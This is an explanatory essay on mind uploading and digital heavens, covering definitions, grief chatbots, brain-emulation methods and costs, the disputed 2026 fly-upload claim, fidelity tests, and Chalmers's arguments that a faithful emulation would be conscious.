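# Uploaded Minds and Digital Afterlives: Consciousness, Moral Status and Disputes over the Rules

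## What mind uploading and a digital heaven would be

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure for copying or moving a person's mind onto a computer. In the usual version, technicians scan a brain in very fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a machine. If the model were faithful enough, it would remember what the person remembered and talk as the person talked, and it could continue to do so long after the body died. Some supporters imagine virtual worlds where such minds would live on in comfort. None of this exists, and there are both engineering and philosophical doubts about whether it ever could. The engineering question is whether anyone can build so faithful a model, and the philosophical one is whether the result would be a conscious person or a very good imitation of one.

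### Emulations, uploads and digital minds

An emulation is a running computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that brain's processing and behaviour. The word comes from computing, where a program can emulate a 1980s game console by reproducing, step by step, what its processor and memory did, so that old games run on a modern laptop. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish this from simulation, which need only match the outward results. An emulation also matches the internal causes that produce them. The console program leaves out the electrical currents in the original chips, because only the stored bits and the operations on them matter to the game. A brain emulation would also leave out some details of the original, and it matters a great deal which ones it can safely omit.

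Brains are noisy and tiny differences in them can grow, so an emulation would not have to do exactly what the original brain would have done. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that its behaviour stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise. For an animal, they suggest that people who knew it should be able to recognise it in the emulation.

An upload is an emulation of a human being, spoken of as a possible person. If the emulation of a retired teacher greeted her former pupils by name, we would naturally call it an upload, but "possible" leaves open whether it is a person. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success runs from a list of the brain's parts to an emulation whose activity resembles that of one individual's brain more than any other's. Above that they put three further achievements: the emulation can fill a human social role, it is conscious, and it is a continuation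 of the original person. They say it is not obvious how these relate to one another or to the lower levels, and they decline to examine them.

A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer, whether it was copied from a brain or designed from the start. Suppose engineers train a program to be the baker in a virtual town. If the baker has a mind, it is a digital mind, but it was not copied from anyone, so the question of whether it is the same person as an original doesn't arise. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, use the term more narrowly, for computer systems capable of subjective experience. They surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Respondents thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected machine-learning systems, which engineers train on data, to become capable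 of it first. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible. That figure is probably too high, because the sample, as Caviola and Saad warn, likely over-represents people who already find digital minds plausible or important.

### Chatbots of the dead

Companies already sell products that are easy to confuse with uploading. Mladin (2024), in *AI and the Afterlife*, a report for the British religion think tank Theos, described the market at the time. Replika, a companion app with over two million users, began as a chatbot to help its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, cope with a friend's death. James Vlahos launched HereAfter AI in 2016, after learning that his father had terminal cancer. Its users record their memories by answering a virtual interviewer's questions, and relatives can later "chat" with the recordings. Funeral operators in China were offering digital likenesses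 of the dead, reportedly for $7,268 or more. Mladin objects to press reports that such programs have the personalities and memories of the deceased. The objection seems right, because the programs have only a record of things the person said.

A chatbot of this kind starts from a person's output, such as messages and recordings, and a language model fills the gaps with something plausible. An upload would copy the brain that produced that output. If a widow asked about an afternoon her husband had never mentioned to anyone, an upload of him could recall it if the scan had captured the memory, while a chatbot could only make something up. Vlahos restricts his app to the recorded material because he thinks such inventions would be a horrible experience for relatives.

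Sandberg and Bostrom think even a rich record is unlikely to close the gap, because it would contain too little information. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Each has its own strength, and they are scattered among some 10²² possible connections. A recording of a person's experiences and actions over a lifetime would contain less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. That is at most two bits per synapse, too few to specify which neurons it joins, let alone how strongly. The argument isn't conclusive, because human brains have a lot in common and nobody would need to infer the common part from recordings. But a few thousand text messages contain far less information than a lifetime's recording.

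Conversation might not be enough to tell an upload from a chatbot imitating the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a personalised Turing test, which an emulation passes if people who knew the original person cannot tell whether the replies come from that person or the emulation. A good chatbot might also pass for an evening, so someone would have to examine how it produced its answers to learn whether it was an upload.

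### Consciousness, sentience and moral status

A being is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, philosophers who work on digital minds, point out that there is something it is like to feel a pain in one's foot or to dream, but nothing it is like to be in dreamless sleep. A thermostat reacts to cold but presumably doesn't feel it.

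Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In humans it is so closely tied to consciousness that distinguishing the two takes some effort. Mogensen and colleagues point out that a digital mind might be conscious without being sentient. For example, it might experience colours and sounds but never find them pleasant or unpleasant. A conscious upload would probably be sentient too, since a faithful copy of a human brain would include whatever makes toothache feel awful and its end a relief.

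Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal, which has moral status if there is a moral reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, whatever the consequences for others. A parked car has no such status, so someone who smashes it wrongs only the owner. If a company deletes an upload that a family has paid to keep running, the family has a complaint whether or not the upload has moral status, and the upload has one too if it does.

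### A heaven and its operator

A digital heaven is a virtual world that people build as a good and lasting home for uploads, usually after bodily death. The most familiar pictures of one come from television. In "San Junipero", a 2016 episode of *Black Mirror*, two young women meet in a beach town that turns out to be a simulation where the dead can live on. Outside the simulation both women are old, and they have to decide whether to stay in it for good. In the Amazon series *Upload*, as Mladin summarises it, the rich get better simulations, and the poor end up in a digital form of solitary confinement when their credit runs out.

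The operator of a virtual world is whoever controls the hardware and software that run it and its residents. A company that runs an online game is an operator in a limited sense, but its players can log off. Uploads could not, so they would depend on their operator. Vanderbeke (2024) dwells on this dependence in *The Digital Hereafter*, a study of uploading in fiction. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), uploads cannot vote or take legal action, so even very rich ones need outside support to keep running. One character wakes up, realises that he is a copy, and tries to end his own run, but his original has removed that option. The novel is not evidence of what real operators would do, but it correctly shows that someone who runs on another person's computer needs that person's cooperation even to stop.

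### Where the idea came from

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the British scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts without interrupting consciousness. By 1956 Arthur C. Clarke had written a novel about a city whose central computer stores the inhabitants' minds between one manufactured body and the next. Vanderbeke credits the pathologist George M. Martin with the first real proposal, in 1971. Martin supposed that future technicians, perhaps after centuries of progress, might copy the information in frozen brains into computers.

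The best-known version comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, whose book *Mind Children* came out in 1988. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes the operation. The patient is awake while a robot surgeon places a hand fitted with instruments on the exposed brain, measures the top few millimetres, and writes a program that models that layer. The surgeon compares the program's signals with those of the living tissue and adjusts the program until they match almost perfectly. The patient can then press and release a button that substitutes the program for the tissue, until satisfied that nothing feels different. After that the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue it replaced, and moves down to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one.

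Moravec wanted this because he thought machines would soon outthink people, and he didn't want to spend a long life listening to them explain their discoveries in baby talk. He wanted a way to join in "without loss of personal identity". He also thought a mind in software could run a thousand times faster, exist in two or more copies, or be restored from a backup without its memories of anything that had happened since. Minds could also trade memories, so freely that Moravec expected the identity he wanted to preserve to lose its present meaning in the long run.

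Twenty years later the idea was respectable enough for a technical workshop, which brought neuroscientists, computer scientists and others to Oxford in May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the discussions into their 2008 roadmap, which sets out what an emulation project would have to scan, model and compute, and which of its assumptions might prove false. The participants deliberately postponed discussion of identity, ethics and social effects. The roadmap was a first draft, and Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, reports that a group is working on a revised edition.

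According to the religion scholar Robert Geraci, the hope behind mind uploading is much older than the engineering. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) compares popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, which describes the end of the present world and the coming of a new one. The apocalyptic writers felt alienated in their world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected God to give people purified bodies fit to live there. Geraci finds parallel views among the technologists, who are frustrated with the limits of bodily life, look forward to a virtual world, and expect to enter it as software, with enhanced minds and immortality through endless copying.

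Moravec's article mostly fits the thesis. It ends with a civilisation that spreads outward from the sun, "converting nonlife into mind" until, perhaps, the entire universe thinks, which reads more like prophecy than robotics. The heavenly world is harder to find, because Moravec's patient wakes up in a robot body and goes exploring. Mladin also sees Christian influence on the idea, but begins its history with Plato and the Gnostics, who regarded the body as a tomb or prison for the soul. The Gnostics hoped to escape the body, unlike the apocalyptic writers in Geraci's account, who hoped for a better one.

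Neither ancestry shows whether uploading would work, since a hope with religious roots can still be technically sound. The resemblance does suggest that religious communities will see uploading as a religious matter, and that some users will treat a virtual world as more than a pastime. Geraci (2010), in *Apocalyptic AI*, the book that followed the article, reports that many residents of the online world Second Life already wished to live there, or somewhere like it, forever. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same dream of escaping the body in more recent talk about technology.

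### The case of Ana

In this invented case, Ana is 70 and belongs to a religious community. When she dies, technicians preserve her brain. Years later, others scan it and run an emulation of it in a virtual town. Her community pays the town's operator. The upload wakes in a bedroom much like Ana's old one, asks after her sister, and says that her knee has stopped hurting.

The remark about the knee does little to show whether anyone in the town is conscious, because a chatbot trained on Ana's letters could have produced it too. If nobody is, the town is an elaborate memorial that the community is paying for because it is comforting.

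If the upload is conscious, it still might not be Ana. It might be a new person, a few minutes old, who has Ana's memories and sincerely believes that she is Ana. The question matters most to Ana at 70, as she considers the consent form, because she may be arranging either her own survival or the creation of a stranger after her death.

Some of what the upload is owed doesn't depend on whether she is Ana. Even if she is a new person rather than Ana, a conscious upload could suffer if the operator cut off her senses, and might have a claim not to be deleted. But any claim to Ana's savings or marriage would depend on whether she is Ana.

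The operator could make enough copies of the upload to fill every house in the street. It could also use Moravec's speed control to make her live a thousand days, nearly three years, for each day that passes outside. Each copy might then have a full claim of her own, and a faster life might deserve a larger share of the town's resources. If so, it would be difficult to hold a fair election there, because copying could quickly turn one resident into the majority.

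Ana's community, the operator and the upload could each claim a say in the rules. The community pays for the town, and may want it to keep the community's day of rest and forbid copying altogether. The operator has the machines and could change either rule overnight. The upload has to live there, and she may have changed her mind about the religion since Ana died.

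## How a brain would be turned into a running emulation

Before Ana's upload could wake in the virtual town, technicians would have to preserve her brain, image it and trace its wiring. They would then have to infer how each cell and synapse behaves, run the model, and give it a body and surroundings. Nobody has done all of this faithfully for any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress in five species and found that brain mapping is improving much faster than the recording of brain activity.

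### From tissue to a running model

Technicians first treat the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, then cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). This destroys the brain, so they would do it after death. If the chemicals reach a region too late, its connections decay and cannot be recovered. Once the brain is preserved, its neurons' activity can no longer be recorded. Researchers can record a laboratory animal's neurons beforehand and use the recordings to tune and check the model. Ana's technicians would have only the tissue, unless someone had put electrodes in her brain while she was alive, and even those would have recorded only a tiny fraction of her neurons.

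The next step is imaging. An electron microscope shows individual synapses but very little of their chemistry, such as which receptors they carry. Without this chemistry, technicians learn which neurons connect but not much about what the connections do. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that a light microscope can show the synapses, along with particular molecules marked by labels. A damaged section leaves a gap in every nerve fibre that crossed it.

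Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Missed synapses matter because synapses are probably where the brain stores memories. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that missing them could erase or distort memories, so the emulation would wake with amnesia. Ana's upload might recognise her sister but not remember the years when they shared a house.

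The images show a neuron's shape but not how it responds to a signal. Modellers have to infer that from its shape and chemistry, or from recordings of similar cells. If they get it wrong, the emulated neurons will fire at the wrong times even though they are connected correctly.

To run the model, a computer updates every neuron in small time steps. According to Linssen and Koene, halving the step typically doubles the computation, while steps that are too coarse can change how the network behaves. The model also needs senses, a simulated or robotic body, and an environment. Without these, even a perfect copy of Ana's brain would see and hear nothing and could not answer a question. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum considers providing these a small obstacle for anyone who has already copied a brain, though his *Everything and More* (2022) is mostly concerned with whether anyone could. He is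 probably right that the body is the easier part, although a ready-made body can also hide a bad copy of a brain.

### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

A simple model neuron has a voltage, V, that rises or falls with its input and leaks back towards a resting level, V₀. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Between firings it follows this rule:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + Σ wⱼ sⱼ(t)

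Here sⱼ(t) is the signal arriving from neuron j at time t, and wⱼ is the strength of that connection, which is positive if the synapse excites the cell and negative if it inhibits it. A wiring diagram, or connectome, shows which neurons belong in the sum. It doesn't give the exact strengths, the threshold or the value of τ, which sets how quickly the voltage leaks away.

Suppose a wiring diagram shows that neurons A and B both connect to C, but not whether each connection excites or inhibits C. If both excite C, it may fire only when A and B are active together. If A excites C and B inhibits it, C may fall silent whenever A and B are active together.

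In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

Wiring can still be surprisingly informative. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the report, and colleagues published a model of over 127,000 neurons in the adult fly brain. They took the connections from the connectome, used predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits, and gave every synapse the same basic strength. They tuned that strength on the circuit that makes a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. But its neurons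 are inactive until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active, so the result is much better evidence about a few reflex-like pathways than about the fly as a whole.

The missing details include receptors and cell types. The number of synapses between two neurons is only a rough guide to the strength of their connection, which also depends on receptors. Cell type matters because two neurons with the same inputs can respond quite differently. Some fire steadily, others fire in bursts, and most of the worm's neurons probably don't fire in the usual sense.

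Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Hungry flies often choose cooler places than well-fed flies do, presumably without any change in their brains' wiring. An emulation without neuromodulators might be stuck with one mood or appetite. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, a family of small signalling molecules, and no existing simulation of it accounts for them.

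Learning rules describe how synapses change with use. Under one common rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens when it fires just after. Without learning rules, an upload with Ana's synapses could remember her childhood but would never form a lasting memory of anything that happened in the town.

Modellers can't simply adjust all these details until the model matches the recordings, because many combinations of settings can produce the same activity. A wrong combination may match the recordings but fail in situations that nobody recorded.

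### Mandelbaum's doubts

Sandberg and Bostrom presented emulation as an engineering problem with a clear measure of progress. Nobody would need to understand the whole brain, only its parts and how they interact. Mandelbaum asks which properties of the parts matter. If the wiring is enough, the task is extremely hard but looks feasible. If neurochemistry matters too, the path is much less clear, and a molecule-for-molecule copy would require too much information to be feasible in the short term. His short term includes 2064, the year by which Sandberg gave emulation a 50% chance of arriving.

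Mandelbaum grants, for the sake of argument, that the mind is physical and that a computer could reproduce every neural event. He also finds it plausible that a state counts as a belief because of what it does. A belief that the kettle is on comes from perception, supports inferences and combines with a wish for tea to send someone to the kitchen. A copy with the same organisation would plausibly have the same belief. He is less confident that it would have experiences, such as seeing green, or motivation. He argues that whether the connectome suffices for those depends on which theory of consciousness is correct.

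Mandelbaum concludes that emulation is, at best, no more compelling than other far-flung routes to superintelligence, and he is also sceptical about using it to achieve immortality. *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that Mandelbaum's paper never discusses the other routes, which leaves the comparison vague. It also identifies three clearer claims in the paper, and says that two are true but long known and the third is false.

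The comparison looks like the weakest part of the case, and the question about relevant properties is much stronger. The worm experiment supports Mandelbaum's suspicion of connectomes, but it does not count against an emulation that includes the missing chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues also treat the necessary level of detail as an open question, and think researchers can answer it only by building and testing models.

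### Worm, fly, mouse and human

The table compares four of the five species, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues. The last column gives the power needed to run simplified models, so a faithful emulation could need considerably more.

| Species | Neurons | Best recording of individual neurons | Wiring map | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half of them | About ten datasets | Ordinary consumer hardware |
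| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Roughly the top third of the brain | Complete female brain and complete male nervous system | One graphics processor (GPU) |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million, read twice a second | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁴ operations a second) and 1–2 terabytes of memory |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 with one probe during surgery | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | 14,012 GPUs, running at least 65 times slower than life |

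The fifth species, the larval zebrafish, has a transparent brain, and researchers have recorded activity in about 80% of it. But nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, let alone every firing.

The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The images alone would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, before compression. In the human sample, reviewers needed over three and a half hours to correct each neuron, and the original release included only 104 corrected cells out of some 16,000.

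The worm is the best evidence that computing power is not the main obstacle. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, and a home computer can run the models, but nobody has emulated it faithfully. One team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict about 14 seconds of activity. Predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Data that combine wiring and activity from the same animal are even rarer.

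Hardware still matters for mammals. The largest GPU that Zanichelli and colleagues mention has 288 gigabytes of memory, so even a simplified mouse brain has to be split between several GPUs, and the connections between them become a bottleneck. But a bigger computer wouldn't supply the missing measurements. In the human-scale simulation, researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion model neurons for about five minutes of biological time. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* explains that they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which is much too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, roughly a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

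Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. They want researchers to measure everything in small animals first, learn how structure predicts function there, and apply what they learn to maps of larger brains. The plan is sensible, but it only works if the relationship between structure and function in flies and fish also holds in people.

### The price of a mouse map

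In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. People would then have to correct the tracing, which would cost $7–21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years.

By 2026 an Asimov Press essay put the figure at about $100 million and five years, crediting three advances. Expansion microscopy can now enlarge tissue twentyfold. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, has developed protein "barcodes" that make each neuron show up in a distinct colour, so software can match its fragments across gaps. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, can check the tracing of about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

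On these figures, the price has fallen at least seventyfold in three years, almost entirely because the new methods replace human correction. But nobody has tested these methods on anything close to a whole brain. E11 Bio's demonstration covered about 10 million cubic microns, roughly a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. At PATHFINDER's quoted speed, checking a whole mouse brain would take over seven million hours, so the project would have to do a lot of it in parallel or find further savings.

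The $100 million would also buy only a map. Somebody would still have to work out how the cells behave and build the emulation. The essay's author nonetheless went from finding brain emulation absurd in 2023 to expecting a running emulation of a human brain within the next few decades. The drop in mapping costs justifies more optimism, but the forecast also depends on progress in inferring function from structure, where the evidence is much weaker.

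### The disputed fly upload

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a cofounder of the startup Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly walking around a sandpit, grooming itself and feeding. A cloud of simulated neurons flickered beside it. A couple of days later Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the claim reached millions of people.

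Eon had combined models built by other groups. The brain came from Shiu's team and the body from a project called NeuroMechFly. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered dust, Eon's program activated the matching sensory neurons in the brain model and ran it for 15 milliseconds. It then converted the activity of a few output neurons into commands such as walk, turn, groom or feed. Routines already in the body model carried out the commands, the fly's senses registered the result, and the loop began again. The flickering neurons came from a separate model of the fly's visual system, and Eon admits in its write-up that this part was largely decorative.

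Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body produced most of the impressive behaviour, and that the connectome only triggered ready-made walking and grooming. A living fly uses neurons in its nerve cord to turn a command into coordinated steps, but Eon's brain model left out the nerve cord. Carboncopies argues that with such a capable body, even a random signal could produce something that looks like fly behaviour. The surroundings were also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the brain model was choosing anything.

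Carboncopies called the demo a clever integration of earlier work but worried that inflated claims would damage the field's credibility. Andregg defends the claims by arguing that uploading comes in degrees. That may be true, but if this system counts as a partial upload, Shiu's brain model was already one before Eon gave it a body. The video also does not show that any particular fly's memories or habits survived, which is what most people would understand by "uploaded".

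### A worm's brain in a fly's body

A team at the University of Washington based an experiment on this objection. *The digital sphinx* describes a simulated fly body controlled by a model based on the worm's connectome. The team kept the worm network fixed and placed trainable artificial neural networks around it, one to feed it information from the body and another to turn its activity into leg movements. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for getting closer to a goal, to make the legs move like those of a real walking fly.

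The sphinx walked even though it had a worm's brain. Worms have no legs, so its success can't mean that the model had captured how a fly's brain controls walking. The trainable parts could learn to produce fly-like steps using a brain that had never controlled legs.

The journal *eLife* published the preprint with three reviews. The reviewers welcomed the warning but thought the experiment needed more work. One pointed out that the team had not tested its claim that a randomly connected network would do just as well, and asked them to try a random network or a shuffled connectome. Another noted that worms move by rhythmic undulation and that walking is rhythmic too, so something real in the worm's wiring might have helped the fly body walk. For a similar reason, the third doubted that the model was scientifically meaningless, and suspected that a worm brain would do worse at something like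 visual navigation.

These criticisms limit what the study can show about worm brains, but behaviour still fails as a test of emulation. Even if the sphinx got a useful rhythm from the worm, it was not an emulation of a fly. The third reviewer also asked how the team could have discovered that their model was bad if they hadn't built it to be bad, a question that anyone who claims to have made an upload will also face.

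### Tests for a true emulation

One test of a model is whether it can predict neural activity that was not used to build it. For a zebrafish benchmark, researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons for two hours while a larva responded to nine kinds of visual scene. They held back one kind to test whether a model could predict activity in response to something new. Carboncopies Foundation also wants an emulation's internal activity to match the animal's, even when the animal isn't performing a task. For example, a fly has an internal compass, a group of neurons that tracks which way it is facing, and its emulation should have one that works the same way. A good prediction score is not enough, because some of the programs that researchers have tried on the zebrafish data are general-purpose video predictors with no model of the fish's wiring.

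A better test is to disturb the system, for example by silencing the same neuron in the fly and in the model to see whether both stop grooming. A program that has only learned the usual patterns of activity will probably fail this test. Trying every pair of neurons in a fly would take about 20 billion measurements, but only about 0.01% of pairs are directly connected. If unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, as one proposal assumes, about two million measurements would be enough. Nobody could safely do this to a living person, so confidence in a human emulation would have to come largely from success with the same methods in animals.

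Neither test would show that the emulation is of one particular individual. Researchers could check this in flies, because even genetically identical flies differ in stable habits, such as a preference for turning left or right. They could scan a left-turner and a right-turner and see whether each emulation had the same bias as the original fly. They could also test memory. Male flies remember being rejected by a female, so an emulation of a rejected male should court less eagerly than an emulation of his inexperienced brother.

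Linssen and Koene would measure fidelity by comparing the emulation with the original person on a wide range of skills and by checking its neural dynamics. They don't expect everyone to agree on a pass mark. Greater detail costs more to collect and run, so they expect several grades of emulation to be available, with the best perhaps affordable only for the wealthy. They therefore recommend a minimum set of standardised tests. Without these, Ana's community would have to rely almost entirely on the operator to tell them how much of her the cheaper grade had left out.

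## The case that a faithful emulation would be conscious

The main reason to think a faithful emulation would be conscious is that experience seems to depend on what the parts of a brain do, and the emulation's parts do the same things. In a faithful upload of Ana, for example, each simulated neuron responds to the others as the original did in her brain. Tests of fidelity compare behaviour and neural activity, so an upload could pass them all and its relatives could still wonder whether it felt anything.

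### Functionalism and substrate independence

According to functionalism, what a system's parts do and how they interact determines its mental states, whatever the parts are made of. A functionalist would describe pain as the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to cause wincing, worry and a call to the doctor. On this view, a machine would be in pain if it had a state whose causes and effects matched those of pain in enough detail.

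The usual defence of functionalism is that very different bodies seem to support the same mental states. Schwitzgebel (2026) points out in *AI and Consciousness* that octopuses plausibly feel pain although their nervous systems are very unlike ours, and that aliens might feel it without any neurons. The octopus example is some evidence that pain doesn't require a human kind of brain. But octopuses also have living neurons, so they provide little evidence about whether silicon could support pain, and the alien example is hypothetical.

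The important part of functionalism for uploads is the substrate-independence thesis. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) quote an earlier paper by Bostrom to state that "mental states can supervene on any of a broad class of physical substrates". Mental states supervene on something if they cannot differ unless it differs too. According to the thesis, a system can also have conscious experiences if it implements the right sort of computational structures and processes. Carbon-based neurons inside a skull can implement them, and silicon processors could in principle do so too.

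The thesis doesn't specify which computations are the right ones, so Bostrom and Shulman separately claim that human brain emulations of high enough fidelity would be conscious. This claim adds little to the thesis, because a sufficiently faithful copy would perform whatever computations make a human brain conscious. They offer both claims tentatively. Computational functionalism is a stronger view. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, define it as the claim that the right computations are both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and describe it as mainstream in philosophy of mind but not the consensus. The argument that Ana's upload would be conscious requires only that the right computations be sufficient.

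The philosopher David Chalmers gives a more exact account of what a copy has to preserve. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, describes a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which they affect each other. In symbols, component i follows a rule of the form

sᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t))

Here sᵢ(t) is the component's state at time t, and x(t) is the input from outside. Further rules determine the system's outputs. A silicon system has the same organisation as a brain if it has a physical component for each of the brain's components, with matching states and rules. According to Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, two such systems in matching states have exactly the same kinds of experience.

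The description has to be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description probably is detailed enough. But matching behaviour isn't enough, so the principle wouldn't apply to a chatbot that merely imitated Ana perfectly.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The philosopher Ned Block found it bizarre that the population of China could have a group mind if people were organised like the neurons in a brain. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for 10¹¹ neurons to produce experience, and yet they do. To get past this clash of intuitions, he imagines a series of small changes:

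1. Assume that a silicon system could have the same organisation as a conscious person but no experience at all.
2. Take a person who is watching a noisy basketball game, and replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron would have. Then replace a neighbouring neuron, and continue until only chips remain.
3. The organisation stays the same at every stage, so the behaviour does too. The person continues to exclaim about the bright red uniforms.
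4. The person was conscious at the start and, by assumption, is not conscious at the end. So experience either vanishes suddenly at some stage or fades over many.
5. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would switch off a whole field of vivid experience. No known law of nature has such a jump, and any particular neuron would be an arbitrary place for one.
6. If it faded, someone halfway through would see pale pink and hear a distant rumble while sincerely reporting bright red and a roar. He would be rational and attentive, and wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
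7. Both outcomes are very implausible. So experience probably remains throughout, and the assumption in step 1 is probably false.

If someone suggests that one neuron is crucial, Chalmers (2014) answers in *Mind Uploading* that surgeons could replace it piece by piece, which raises the question, for each piece, of whether that piece is crucial.

Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. It is about how nature works and doesn't try to show that an unconscious copy is inconceivable, so even someone who thinks experience is more than a physical process could accept the conclusion.

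### The switch between two circuits

The fading argument leaves open whether the chips would produce the same experiences as the neurons or different ones, perhaps blue instead of red. Chalmers tries to rule out the second possibility with a version he calls "dancing qualia". Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

Suppose that a woman sees an apple as red, and that a silicon copy of her sees it as blue. Consider the brains in between, with 10% of the neurons replaced by silicon, then 20%, and so on. At least one of these 10% replacements must noticeably change the experience, because ten unnoticeable changes can't lead from red to blue.

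Surgeons build a silicon copy of that tenth of the woman's brain, install it beside the original circuit, and connect both to a switch. When she flips the switch, the apple turns from red to blue in her experience, and flipping it back turns it red again. But both circuits do the same job, so she cannot react to the change and would report that nothing had happened. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than unnoticed fading. According to Mogensen (2025), *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, he later came to think the fading argument was the stronger of the two.

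The switch can't rule out a very slight change of shade, because a person might well miss it. Surgeons also can't switch between circuits that run at different speeds, so the argument doesn't strictly show that an accelerated upload would see the same red as Ana. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone could change the colours someone sees, and he is probably right.

### Whether an exact replacement is possible

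Some philosophers doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Butlin and Lappas cite Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that diffuse electrical patterns across the brain may help explain the character of experience, and that these patterns depend on the brain's chemistry. They also cite Rosa Cao for the view that very different materials can't readily reproduce the fine details of neural activity.

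Chalmers replies that his principle would hold even if silicon could not do what a neuron does, because it applies only to systems with the same organisation. That is correct, but it doesn't help Ana much, because she needs to know whether an upload that someone could really build would be conscious.

Unlike the thought experiment, Ana's upload doesn't require anyone to make chips work inside living tissue, because the computer only has to calculate what the tissue would have done. But if diffuse electrical patterns affect when neurons fire, the emulation has to include them. An emulation that left them out would have a different organisation from Ana's brain, and the replacement argument would not cover it. The argument therefore supports the more detailed grades of emulation much better than the less detailed ones.

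### Whether the person would notice

The fading argument depends heavily on the idea that a rational, attentive person could not be so wrong about their own experience. The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers answers that the patient's horror would have to show up somewhere in his brain's processing, and that it could not, because the chips and the remaining neurons do only what the original neurons would have done.

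That seems a good answer to Searle, but the patient might still lose his experience without suspecting it. Some people with brain damage are blind and insist that they can see. Chalmers says that their reasoning is impaired and the patient's is not. Mogensen reports Block's objection that the patient's introspection is also malfunctioning if it misses so much. Chalmers can call the patient healthy only by assuming that health depends on organisation, which a critic need not accept.

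Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a similar objection to the switch. He thinks it is not at all absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience if exactly the same signals pass from the back of the brain to the front.

These objections are fairly strong. The evidence that people notice large changes in their experience comes from ordinary brains, where the processing changes along with the experience. Chalmers's cases keep the processing fixed, so the evidence may not apply to them. His reply is that the molecules in our brains change all the time, so if a change of material could alter experience without anyone noticing, the colours we see might be changing now. A critic could answer that this turnover only replaces living tissue with more living tissue, but would then have to explain why the difference between living and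 non-living material matters.

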